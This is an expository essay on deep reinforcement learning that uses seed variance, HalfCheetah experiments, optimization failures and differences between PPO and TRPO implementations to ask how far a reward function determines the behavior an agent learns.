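# Random-seed variance in deep reinforcement learning as evidence that reward underdetermines learned behavior

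## What a reward function fixes and where chance enters training

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program called an agent. A designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives each of the agent's actions a numerical score during training, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to raise its scores. In deep reinforcement learning, the algorithm adjusts a neural network, often with millions of weights. Researchers have used the method on simulated robots, Atari games, Go and, more recently, language models.

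Two agents trained with the same reward function, algorithm and environment often score differently when only the seed, the number that starts the program's random generators, is changed. This happened with a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. Some pairs reach the same score by different strategies. These results cast doubt on the common assumption that a reward function describes the agent it produces, so that rewarding speed produces an agent that is after speed. A reward function underdetermines behavior if it is compatible with several behaviors and does not select among them. Differences between seeds look like direct evidence of this, but whether they are depends on the kind of difference, and so on how training works.

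### The training loop

At each step the agent receives an observation. Its policy, the learned mapping from what it observes to the actions it takes, assigns a probability to each available action, and the program samples one. The environment moves to a new state and the reward function returns a number. Over an episode these numbers add up to the return,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

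After some number of steps, the algorithm updates the network's weights. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, directly raises the probability of actions that did better than expected. Deep Q-learning instead trains the network to estimate the return that would follow each action. The agent then mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, called the greedy action, and occasionally takes a random one.

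Then the loop starts again, and the changed policy generates the next data. This is the main difference from ordinary supervised learning, where an image classifier learns from the same dataset however badly it performs. A reinforcement learner that stops turning left early on gets no more data about what lies to the left. The reward function's only role in the loop is to assign a number to each step the agent actually takes.

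### From reward and seed to policy

One complete execution of this procedure, from initial weights to final policy, is a run. It is convenient to write a run as a function:

π = F(R, E, A, C, s)

Here π is the final policy, R the reward function, E the environment, A the algorithm as a paper would describe it, C the code and machine that run it, and s the seed. If every input is fixed, the output should be too. Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) tested this in *GzDRL* by training a simulated drone to hover. Five PPO runs with the same seed each ended with an average return of 18.43, and a fingerprint computed from the network's parameters matched across runs at every checkpoint. Five runs, each with a different seed, averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27, and no two sets of parameters matched.

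If R, E, A and C are fixed and s is drawn at random, F yields a probability distribution over policies. Each run is one draw from that distribution, which is why results vary between runs. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) builds its definitions on this view. It measures an algorithm's consistency by drawing two policies from the distribution and averaging the divergence between their action probabilities over the states that such policies tend to visit. The measure sensibly excludes return, since policies with similar returns can behave quite differently.

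Comparing two reward functions therefore means comparing two distributions of learned behavior, which may overlap. The language-model study *Why2Speak* (2026) trained with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for faithfulness, using three seeds each, and scored the results on a behavioral measure called the dependence gap. The accuracy runs scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the faithfulness runs scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The spread within the accuracy runs is about three times the difference between the two averages. Three seeds are too few to describe either distribution, but they show that a single run per reward could have ranked either reward higher.

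### Where chance enters

"Seed" is shorthand for several sources of randomness. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a version of deep Q-learning that let them switch these sources on one at a time. They trained groups of five agents on Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the five final scores as a share of their mean.

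| Source left free | What differed between the five runs | Spread of final scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0% |
| Hardware arithmetic | Tiny numerical differences on the graphics processor | 12.4% |
| Sampled actions | Which random exploratory moves the agent made, and when | 16.9% |
| Initial weights | The network before any training | 43.6% |
| Batch order | Which stored experiences each update used | 6.7% |
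| Environment | When the game repeated the previous action and ignored the chosen one | 37.7% |

The ranking is not very reliable. Each group has only five runs, and for final scores, the significant difference that Nagarajan and colleagues report is between initial weights and hardware arithmetic, at a lenient 10% level. Batch order has the smallest spread when each run is scored by its last network, but one of the larger spreads (21.5%) when each is scored by its best. Each source does seem to have been enough on its own to make runs differ. The hardware row is striking because the algorithm, seeds and starting network were all the same, yet rounding differences still grew into visibly different players. The same fully deterministic program also gave different learning curves on two machines, which is why C includes the machine.

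Environments that generate their own levels add another source of chance, since the seed can also determine which mazes or maps the agent trains on. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) points out that in one such environment a run's score also depends on which maps the experimenter tests it on and on luck within the test episodes, so two scores can differ even when the policies do not. Only differences between the policies bear on what a reward function fixes. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) had found the same problem in Atari games by playing each of ten trained agents a hundred times. In some cases each agent's own scores varied so widely that scores from a few games per agent would have looked like a difference between seeds. In Space Invaders, by contrast, two peaks appeared only when they pooled the agents' scores.

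### Why small differences grow

Nagarajan and colleagues call the mechanism a cascading effect. A small difference in weights eventually changes an action, which changes what the agent experiences, which changes the weights further. In every group where they left a source of chance uncontrolled, the scores started close together and spread as training went on.

Supervised learning lacks this feedback, and it varies less. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated each experiment a hundred times and measured the gap between the 5th- and 95th-percentile runs as a percentage of the possible range of scores. The gap never exceeded 5% in their supervised experiments, which included image classifiers. It averaged 29% for PPO over 21 simulated control tasks, and 12% for TD-MPC, a newer method that plans with a learned model of its environment.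 The comparison with supervised learning is rough because classification accuracy and return are different quantities. The difference between PPO and TD-MPC suggests that the spread also depends a good deal on the algorithm.

Experiments from 2021 and 2022, on agents much smaller than today's, examined this feedback. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. In one condition, they let the agent collect 100 data points, updated its network 100,000 times on those alone, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million further steps of experience. No practitioner would train this way, but the agent also did badly in a second experiment with a less extreme setting, nine updates per step instead of one. When the researchers gave that agent's stored experience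 to a newly initialized network, the new network learned quickly and approached the best attainable performance. This showed that the experience was sufficient but the first network could no longer learn from it. Nikishin and colleagues call this tendency to overfit early experience the primacy bias. They found that periodically re-initializing part or all of the network, while keeping the stored experience, raised average scores on both Atari and robot tasks.

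Even agents trained on identical data can learn different behavior. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave two networks different initial weights and trained both on the same batches in the same order. Only one network's play produced the data. The other, passive network generally played much worse, and across 57 Atari games the two networks ranked different actions best in more than 75% of states on average. Their value estimates tended to agree for actions the active network usually took and were less correlated for other actions. An agent that acts on its own mistaken estimates soon collects data that correct them. The passive network's choices produced no training data, so its errors about rarely tried actions persisted.

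The policy also changes constantly within a single run. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often the greedy action changes during deep Q-learning on Atari games. One update changed it in roughly 10% of states. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, the median guess was 1,000. Late in training, when scores were flat and play in Pong was arguably optimal, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states. Two snapshots taken one update apart can therefore differ in behavior and score the same. Schaul and colleagues explain this partly by a policy's null space, the set of policies that have the same value as it does in every state. They also found that the network was mostly not swapping actions known to be equivalent, so exact equivalence cannot fully explain the changes. Their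 results concern methods that estimate the value of actions, and they had only preliminary evidence on other types of method.

Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, tested whether the start of training determines how a run turns out. On five robot-control tasks chosen for their high variance, they started pairs of runs from the same initial weights and the same initial experience and let everything else vary. The scores within a pair were barely correlated. This is compatible with the Breakout result, where initial weights gave the largest spread, because that experiment varied only the weights, while this one fixed them and left all the other sources of variation free. If training amplifies any disturbance, one is enough to separate two runs, and removing one among many will not make their results similar.

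### Four ways in which runs can differ

An agent on a three-by-three grid starts in the top-left corner and can move up, down, left or right; a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends at the bottom-right corner. If two training runs on this grid produce different agents, one may have failed to learn, or the two may have found different policies with equal or nearly equal return. They may also differ only in situations that training never produced, or they may act alike but compute their actions differently.

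An agent's failure to learn is a failure to optimize the reward, so it reveals little about what the reward leaves open. An agent that wanders for ten steps has a return of −10, and the reward function ranks it below any agent that takes four. Much of the variance in published scores seems to come from such failures. In one of Tanaka and Mahmood's tasks, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of PPO runs failed, producing a separate peak of scores near zero. Bjorck and colleagues traced many of their worst runs to a numerical fault in which overly large signals inside the network pushed its actions to their limits and nearly stopped learning. A combination of small repairs cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks by more than a factor of three without changing the reward functions. Score variance that such repairs remove is not evidence of underdetermination.

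Now suppose both agents succeed. A shortest path across the grid has two moves right and two moves down in some order, and there are 4!/(2!·2!) = 6 such orders. Each has a return of −4, or −(1 + γ + γ² + γ³) with discounting. The reward function ranks all six equally, so it cannot explain why an agent takes one rather than another. There are more optimal policies than paths, because moving right and moving down are equally good in four of the squares, which gives 2⁴ = 16 deterministic policies that act optimally from every square. Each square has the same value under all 16. In general, as *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients* (2024) notes, there may be many optimal policies, but they share one value function, and breaking the ties between actions in every possible way generates the full set. In an actual run of Q-learning, the estimates for "right" and "down" at the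 start would both be close to −4, and some leftover error would determine the choice.

There is a good mathematical objection to relying heavily on such ties. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) concludes that the optimal policy is unique in almost every environment. Its argument is that the difference in performance between two policies is a real analytic function (a kind of smooth function) of the environment's parameters, and such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. A grid with exactly equal step costs is a special case that arises because designers tend to choose round numbers.

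Chance can still decide between paths that are nearly tied. Suppose entering the center square carries an extra penalty of 0.01. Four of the six paths cross it and now have a total penalty of 4.01, while the two along the edge still total 4. The edge paths are now optimal, so an agent that goes through the center has, strictly speaking, failed to optimize. But if a learner's estimates are off by more than 0.01, chance will determine its path, as it did when the paths were exactly tied. Exact ties are underdetermination in the full sense, while near-ties border on optimization failure, though the two are hard to tell apart when predicting what the agent will do.

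Hussing and colleagues offer some evidence that realistic tasks leave this kind of room. They changed how an algorithm sets the randomness of its policy, and across 18 robot-control tasks the divergence between separately trained policies fell by up to two orders of magnitude while performance stayed competitive. If the reward had already determined how successful agents behave, the algorithm would have had little divergence to reduce. Part of the drop may simply come from added randomness, because the method pulls every run toward the same uniformly random policy, and agents that act more randomly diverge less.

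Some reward functions do have only one optimal policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that any policy is optimal under some reward function, and that a deterministic policy can be made the only optimal one, in effect by penalizing every action it would not take. A designer could single out one path across the grid this way, but would have to know the policy already to write the reward function, which removes much of the reason for learning it.

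Situations that training never visits raise a different problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that a policy that achieves the best possible value from the start takes optimal actions in every history it can itself reach. Elsewhere, its return from the start does not constrain its actions. Each of the grid's six shortest paths uses four of the eight non-final squares, so a policy can take any of the four actions in each of the other four squares without changing its return. This gives 6 × 4⁴ = 1,536 deterministic policies with a return of −4. Exploration narrows this freedom in practice, since a learning agent enters most squares at some point and learns something there.

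The reward function cannot narrow down behavior in situations that no training episode contains. If a red ball is placed off the agent's usual path after training, one policy may detour to it, another may keep away from it, and a third may walk past it, even though all three have a return of −4 on the original grid. The designer's rule does cover this case, since every step still gives −1 and the detour is therefore a mistake. But the network never receives the rule as an input. It is only updated using the rewards, and during training the rule "each step gives −1" produces exactly the same rewards as the rule "each step gives −1 and a ball gives +5", so further optimization on the original grid could not distinguish them. How a given network responds to the ball then depends on its initial weights and everything else that shaped it, and in maze experiments the object an agent goes for has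 depended on the seed. Here the rewards delivered in training underdetermine behavior, and unlike in a tie, this can happen even when the designer's rule does not score the behaviors equally.

Finally, two agents may take the same path for different reasons. Suppose both go right twice and then down twice, but one network counts its steps while the other moves right until it detects a wall and then turns down. Any reward function defined over states and actions gives both networks the same reward as long as their behavior matches. On a four-by-four grid, the first agent's count runs out two squares short of the goal, while the second agent continues to the corner. An internal difference like this may or may not eventually change behavior off-distribution, meaning in kinds of situations that did not occur in training. If a value is an internal state that makes an agent seek an outcome, the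 difference matters for claims about the agent's values either way, because two runs could behave identically throughout training and still have different values.

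## Identical HalfCheetah runs that scored differently

The simplest way for two runs to differ is in how much reward their agents collect. HalfCheetah, a standard test task for robot control, is a good place to study this because its reward function is short and its purpose is obvious. The robot is a flat, two-dimensional cheetah with one front leg and one back leg. At each step the policy receives 17 numbers describing the position and motion of the body, and it sets six torques, one for each thigh, shin and foot. The reward, as Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* documentation gives it for the current version of the task, is

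r = forward velocity − 0.1 × (sum of the six squared torques)

The second term mildly discourages large torques. An episode lasts 1,000 steps of 0.05 simulated seconds each, and it continues even if the robot falls over.

### Ten runs in two groups

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained agents on HalfCheetah with TRPO (trust region policy optimization), an algorithm that makes successful actions more likely while limiting how far each update can move the policy. They ran it ten times, changing only the seed, and randomly split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' learning curves, which show average return as training proceeds, were far apart. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the noise in the data, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016 when averaged over all of training. Anyone shown the two curves labeled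 as different algorithms would have concluded that one was better. Most of the papers that Henderson and colleagues surveyed reported five runs or fewer.

All ten of Henderson and colleagues' runs are draws from one distribution, so a significant difference between the groups is a false alarm by construction. Their conclusion that seeds alone can produce statistically different distributions therefore cannot be literally right. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and a perfectly calibrated test at the 5% level would flag about six of them. The exact p-value from the TRPO experiment also deserves little weight, because an average of many tests along a curve is not a standard test. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) deliberately produced the same kind of false alarm in *How Many Random Seeds?*. They compared two unnamed algorithms on HalfCheetah with five runs each, found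 a significant difference (p = 0.031), and then revealed that both were the same implementation of DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which learns to estimate the value of actions and shifts its policy toward those with high estimates.

The split shows that the single distribution is wide, because no grouping could have visibly separated the curves if all ten agents had scored about the same. Colas and colleagues measured this kind of spread more directly in ten DDPG runs on HalfCheetah, which had an average score of 3,690 and a standard deviation of 1,086. When they collected 42 runs, the scores seemed to form two clusters. Larger groups agree better. *GEP-PG* (2018) repeatedly drew groups of 20 from 40 DDPG runs and could tell two groups apart at most 5% of the time.

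### HalfCheetah and Hopper

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues had reported the split earlier, in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017). The two papers share several authors and have identical HalfCheetah statistics, so they apparently describe the same ten runs and are not independent replications. In the earlier paper, the two groups of TRPO runs did not differ significantly on Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot (t = 2.22, p = 0.18). Islam and colleagues could not get stable results with DDPG on either robot, even after tuning the settings.

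Despite the test results, HalfCheetah runs seem to vary less than Hopper runs. At the end of TRPO training, the standard deviation of returns was 444 on an average of 5,011 for HalfCheetah (9%) and 797 on an average of 2,421 for Hopper (33%). These figures may mix differences between runs with differences between episodes, but they suggest a simple explanation for the test results. Hopper falls easily, and a fall ends the episode early, which adds noise to every score and makes a gap between groups harder to detect. HalfCheetah episodes always run to full length, so a difference between policies shows up more clearly.

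Islam and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why changes to an algorithm's settings affected HalfCheetah more than Hopper. They conjecture, but did not test, that HalfCheetah's steadier dynamics give it fewer ways to fail, while Hopper's quick failures add outside variance.

### What the score leaves out

Neither paper compared how the ten agents moved. The return on HalfCheetah contains very little information about this, as a short calculation shows. Velocity is distance divided by time and each step lasts 0.05 seconds, so adding up the velocities over an episode gives 20 times the distance covered in meters. Without discounting, this means

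return = 20 × distance − total torque penalty

The torques lie between −1 and 1, so the penalty is at most 0.1 × 6 × 1,000 = 600. An agent that scores 3,000 has therefore covered between 150 and 180 meters in 50 seconds. The score does not measure which leg pushed the robot forward or whether it stayed upright. Two of the TRPO agents could have had the same gait at different speeds, or quite different gaits.

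Henderson and colleagues illustrated the problem with Swimmer, a simulated robot in a water-like fluid. An agent can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. Its learning curve rises as if it were learning to swim, and the researchers could tell the difference only by watching videos of the policy.

### The objection from failed optimization

One objection to citing unequal HalfCheetah scores as evidence of underdetermination is that a failure to optimize a reward reveals little about what behavior the reward leaves open. An agent that covers 250 meters always scores higher than one that covers 150, because the extra 100 meters earn 2,000 points and the torque penalties can differ by at most 600.

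Results from other algorithms support this objection. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) tested a method that randomly perturbs a policy's parameters and moves them in the directions that scored better. Across 100 seeds per task, HalfCheetah was the robot task on which this method was least sensitive to the seed. For SAC (soft actor-critic), *OffCon³* (2021) reports HalfCheetah returns of 16,784 ± 292 with its own implementation and 12,219 ± 4,899 with the original code. The reward function alone cannot explain a spread that shrinks this much when the implementation changes.

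Low scores can have different causes, however. In the random-search experiments, some seeds were slow and would have reached high returns with more training. Others led to locally optimal behaviors, which no small change to the policy improves. More training may never help these seeds catch up, because an algorithm that improves its policy in small steps has nothing to push it out of a local optimum, even though the reward function ranks better policies higher. HalfCheetah may well contain such obstacles. *GEP-PG* describes a cliff near the best achievable scores, where a robot that runs slightly too fast can fall and lose much of its return.

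The objection applies more narrowly when a run is stuck at a local optimum. The reward function still determines which of two policies is better, so this is not underdetermination in the strict sense. But if training reliably stops at several different local optima, predicting what the trained agent will do requires knowing which one it reached, and the reward function's ranking does not provide that information. Henderson and colleagues published only group averages for their split, so we cannot tell how many of the weaker TRPO runs were slow and how many were stuck.

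### Repairing the runs that failed

Bjorck and colleagues' paired runs showed that a shared starting point did little to equalize scores. Their work also provides the best evidence that such variance can come from faulty optimization. They trained DrQ-v2, an agent that learns to control simulated bodies from camera images, 40 times on each of their five high-variance tasks. On a task in which a two-legged figure learns to walk, most runs did well, but several had made no progress after 500 of the 1,000 training episodes, and most of those made none in the second half either. Apart from these failures, scores on the task varied fairly little.

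They then ruled out three possible causes. The first was that the walking task was so delicate that an agent needed a lucky early discovery. When they replaced some of a trained agent's actions with random ones, its score declined gradually as the share of random actions grew. The second was poor early processing of the images, but starting the image-processing layers with weights from a successful run barely changed the average standard deviation across the five tasks (174, against 181 before). The third was a lack of reward to learn from, but the failed walking runs received some reward from the beginning.

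They traced the fault to the last stage of the policy network. DrQ-v2 computes a number x for each joint and squeezes it into the allowed range with tanh(x), which flattens out toward −1 and 1. Learning depends on the slope of this function, 1 − tanh²(x), which is 1 at x = 0 but only about 0.0002 at x = 5. When the slope is that small, the network receives almost no signal about how to change the action. All the walking runs seem to have started with joints pushed near their limits, where this happens. Most moved out of this range and then improved steadily, while the failed runs stayed there.

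Bjorck and colleagues mainly repaired the agent by rescaling the signals entering the final layer of both the policy and value networks to a fixed overall size. They also added a very small penalty on large values of x and, for the first 10,000 steps, an extra training task that improves image processing. The penalty is part of the algorithm's training objective, and the environment's rewards stayed the same. The table compares 40 runs of the original agent with 40 of the repaired one.

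| Task | Mean score, original | Mean score, repaired | Standard deviation, original | Standard deviation, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (walk) | 769.1 | 964.2 | 350.1 | 6.2 |
| Hopper (hop) | 176.2 | 231.1 | 90.3 | 40.8 |
| Reacher (hard) | 678.0 | 893.4 | 167.3 | 120.0 |
| Finger (turn, hard) | 278.6 | 653.5 | 221.2 | 183.1 |
| Acrobot (swing up) | 122.0 | 227.7 | 76.0 | 59.0 |

On the walking task, nearly all the variance disappeared and the average rose, as you would expect if a few failed runs had caused both the variance and the lower average. On the other four tasks, the standard deviation fell proportionally less, although the average score rose proportionally more. Across all 21 tasks, the repairs cut the average standard deviation by more than half. Four of the five tasks with the most remaining variance had sparse rewards, meaning that the agent gets no reward until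 it succeeds.

Bjorck and colleagues traced part of the remaining variation to another feature of the algorithm. DrQ-v2 keeps two estimates of each action's value and trains both toward the lower one to avoid overestimating. When almost every reward is zero, one estimate can settle at zero and pull the other down too. When the researchers trained toward the average instead and continued the image-processing task throughout, the variation between runs fell by more than a factor of three in total. Rare rewards may therefore make runs differ more, even if they define the best outcome just as clearly.

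It is uncertain how far this explains the HalfCheetah split. In the comparable task that Bjorck and colleagues used, a cheetah learns to run from images. The standard deviation on that task was only 7% of the mean before the repair, and the repaired agent did worse than the original until they raised the learning rate. The TRPO settings that Henderson and colleagues list have no tanh at the output, so this fault probably did not cause the spread in their scores. Bjorck and colleagues tested a single agent and say that the effective repairs are likely to depend on the algorithm, so their experiment does not show that every wide spread of scores has a repairable cause.

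### Predicting the score

A weaker claim holds despite the objection. Someone who knew the HalfCheetah reward function, the task and the algorithm could not have predicted whether a given DDPG run would score 2,600 or 4,800, each about one standard deviation from the average. The algorithm directly optimizes return, so return should be the easiest thing about an agent to predict from its reward function.

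Knowing which algorithm scores higher on average only weakly predicts which of two individual runs will score higher. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) ran SAC and TD3, an improved relative of DDPG, 192 times each on HalfCheetah. SAC's average score was 0.93 standard deviations higher. If the scores were normally distributed, a random TD3 run would still beat a random SAC run about one time in four. The problem persists with newer software. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) evaluated 21 HalfCheetah agents trained by SAC or PPO with default settings, and excluded five from part of its analysis because their returns were too unstable.

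The repaired walking agent's score, however, had a standard deviation under 1% of its mean, so it was predictable from the reward, the task and the algorithm without knowing the seed. Training on a reward function therefore doesn't always produce unpredictable scores. Whether it does depends on how reliably the algorithm optimizes the reward, which the reward function does not specify.

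## The same algorithm and reward in different code

An algorithm's implementation also affects how reliably it optimizes a reward. A paper describes an algorithm in a few equations and a list of settings, and programmers make many further choices to implement it. In the notation π = F(R, E, A, C, s), these choices belong to C. Because they affect the results, the algorithm's name is not enough to describe a training procedure.

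Henderson and colleagues compared three public implementations of TRPO and three of DDPG. The table gives the average return after two million steps with their default network size, and its standard error over five seeds. Baselines is OpenAI's collection of algorithm code, and rllab and rllabplusplus are two other research codebases.

| Algorithm and code | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, original code | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
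| TRPO, rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| TRPO, Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |
| DDPG, Baselines | 4,198 ± 606 | 1,632 ± 459 |
| DDPG, rllabplusplus | 2,771 ± 535 | 593 ± 155 |
| DDPG, rllab | 1,573 ± 385 | 749 ± 271 |

On HalfCheetah, the original TRPO code scored more than nine times as high as the Baselines version. The gap is about six times its standard error, so the choice of seeds is unlikely to explain it. On Hopper, the Baselines version scored slightly higher, so neither program is better on both tasks.

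Some of the gap may come from settings that a careful paper would report, rather than from the code itself. The rllab version of TRPO estimated returns with a linear function because rllab offered no neural network for this, and in at least one comparison Henderson and colleagues gave rllab and the original code larger batches of data. Still, someone who knew only that an agent had learned HalfCheetah with TRPO could not have guessed its score to within a factor of two.

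### What PPO's code adds

PPO's published description centers on ratio clipping, which is supposed to keep each policy update small. The algorithm divides the probability that the new policy gives an action by the probability that the old policy gave it. Once this ratio leaves a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further out in the direction that looked beneficial no longer increases the training objective.

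*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) lists nine further features in the standard Baselines code that the PPO paper leaves out or barely describes.

| Feature | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Value clipping | Stops adjusting a return estimate once it has moved a set distance toward its target |
| Reward scaling | Divides each reward by a running measure of spread |
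| Orthogonal initialization | Sets the starting weights by a special rule, with a different scale for each layer |
| Learning-rate annealing | Shrinks the size of updates as training goes on |
| Reward clipping | Cuts off rewards outside a preset range, such as −10 to 10 |
| Observation normalization | Rescales observations to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 |
| Observation clipping | Cuts off extreme observations |
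| Tanh activations | Uses the tanh function between the network's layers |
| Gradient clipping | Caps the overall size of the gradient behind each update |

Reward scaling works as follows. At each step the program updates a discounted running sum of past rewards,

Rₜ = γRₜ₋₁ + rₜ

and adds Rₜ to a record of all such sums so far. It then divides the new reward rₜ by the standard deviation of that record and passes the result to the learner. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 2 early in training, when the standard deviation is 10. The learner receives 0.2. If the robot later runs faster and the standard deviation rises to 100, the same reward of 2 reaches the learner as 0.02.

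Orthogonal initialization happens once, before training. The program draws random weights for each layer, makes the layer's weight vectors perpendicular to one another, and multiplies them by a fixed scale, so the seed affects only their directions. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) gives this scale as √2 for the hidden layers and only 0.01 for the policy's last layer. Because the last layer's weights are so small, an untrained robot chooses torques that average close to zero whatever it observes, and random exploration spreads out evenly from there. The DrQ-v2 runs that never learned to walk had started with joints near their limits, which this initialization would make less likely.

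### PPO's advantage over TRPO

Engstrom and colleagues had enough computing power to test the first four features in every combination, for a total of 16 versions of PPO. They trained each version on two simulated walking tasks, Walker2d and Humanoid, with five seeds and a range of learning rates, and kept the best learning rate for each. They found that reward scaling, initialization and annealing each markedly affected the scores, and that the highest scores required all three, but they found no evidence that value clipping helped.

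They then trained agents with PPO and TRPO, each with and without the additions, to separate the effects of the additions from those of the core algorithm. Each average below comes from at least 80 agents.

| Task | TRPO | TRPO with additions | PPO without additions | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

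Standard PPO beats plain TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Without the additions, PPO falls 56 points behind on Walker2d and leads by only 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid. By this calculation, the additions account for all of PPO's advantage on Walker2d, 79% on Hopper and 60% on Humanoid. Giving the additions to TRPO instead closes 52% of the gap on Walker2d and 90% on Hopper, and puts TRPO ahead of PPO on Humanoid. The two calculations differ because the additions help the two algorithms by different amounts, but in both, the additions account for more than half of PPO's advantage on every task.

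The second calculation probably makes TRPO look a little better than it should, since the researchers searched for its best combination of additions and gave it an extra schedule, while PPO kept its standard set. They also slightly overstate their case in concluding that the core algorithm has no significant effect once the additions are held fixed, because on Humanoid the confidence intervals for TRPO and PPO without additions do not overlap.

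Engstrom and colleagues also removed ratio clipping from PPO and kept a tuned set of additions. This version was indistinguishable from full PPO on Hopper and Humanoid, but on Walker2d it scored 2,867 against full PPO's 3,292, with confidence intervals that again did not overlap. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarizes the result as no distinguishable difference, which is inaccurate for Walker2d.

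Ratio clipping did not keep the ratios within their limits. Each round of updates starts with the new policy equal to the old one, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect on the first step, which can move a ratio well outside the limits. On Humanoid, the largest ratios repeatedly exceeded the limit both with and without the additions. But the average change in the policy per update kept growing through training without the additions, while with them it peaked halfway through and then fell. The additions therefore changed the course of training as well as the final score.

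Many other algorithms have as much unpublished detail as PPO. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) implemented more than 50 such choices for PPO and related algorithms and trained over 250,000 agents to compare them. An ICLR Blog Track post lists 37 details of PPO, including one that presses the fire button in Atari games that don't start until it is pressed. Anecdotally, nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI knows where that detail came from. The post also reports that three versions of OpenAI's PPO code scored 275, 114 and 409 on Breakout. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), accordingly treats the implementation as part of the algorithm.

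### Five PPO libraries on 56 games

Researchers often treat different implementations of an algorithm as if they were the same. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, identified 23 papers that did so. They then tested five widely used PPO libraries: Baselines, Stable Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou. Using the same settings for all five, they trained five agents per library on each of 56 Atari games, for a total of 280 runs per library.

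Agents from Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL beat a professional human tester's score in 50% of runs, while agents from RLlib and Tianshou did so in under 15%. Tianshou's developers traced their library's poor results to a misleading code example in its repository. RLlib's developers had not responded about PPO by publication, so the cause of RLlib's poor results remains unknown.

The three better libraries performed about equally overall but differed significantly on nine of the 56 games. At the 5% level, about three games would show a difference by chance, and a few of the nine have p-values only slightly below the cutoff. Others have p-values far too small to be explained by chance. On Chopper Command, agents from Baselines averaged 841 points, while agents from Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL averaged 5,519 and 6,057.

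Hundal and colleagues searched the code for causes and found one in the limit on episode length. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL capped episodes at 108,000 frames, while Baselines let them run longer. When the researchers imposed the same cap on Baselines and retrained, the score differences on three games disappeared. Baselines' average score fell from 2.09 million to 0.85 million on Atlantis, and rose from −13.4 to −3.0 on Double Dunk and from −14.2 to −3.9 on Tennis. Two differences in how the libraries handled gradients did not matter.

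They attribute this to the effect of longer episodes on training. The difference may also arise partly because similar agents just played for longer, since the uncapped score was further from zero in all three games. That would be a difference in the environment and the measurement, and would imply little about the policies. For the other six games, the developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL suggested two more inconsistencies, in value clipping and in the handling of time limits, which Hundal and colleagues did not test.

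They also used the Stable Baselines3 code to repeat three experiments in which Islam and colleagues had looked for the best DDPG settings on HalfCheetah. The recommended batch size still performed best, but the recommended network was no better than a smaller one, and leaving the rewards unscaled no longer had an advantage. The best settings for training on a given reward can therefore depend on the code.

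### The stated reward and the learner's signal

Some of these choices change the reward before the learner uses it. The stated reward is the number that the environment's reward function returns, and researchers usually report scores in it. The learner's signal is the number that the code uses in its updates. If two programs have the same stated reward but different signals, a difference between their agents is weak evidence of underdetermination, because the agents did not learn from the same reward.

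The mildest change is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. This scales every return by the same factor, so the ranking of policies stays the same and the reward underdetermines behavior to the same extent. The scaling can still make optimization fail. Henderson and colleagues found that DDPG failed to learn HalfCheetah when they multiplied its rewards by factors below 0.01. PPO's reward scaling divides by a number that changes during training, so it preserves the ranking only approximately.

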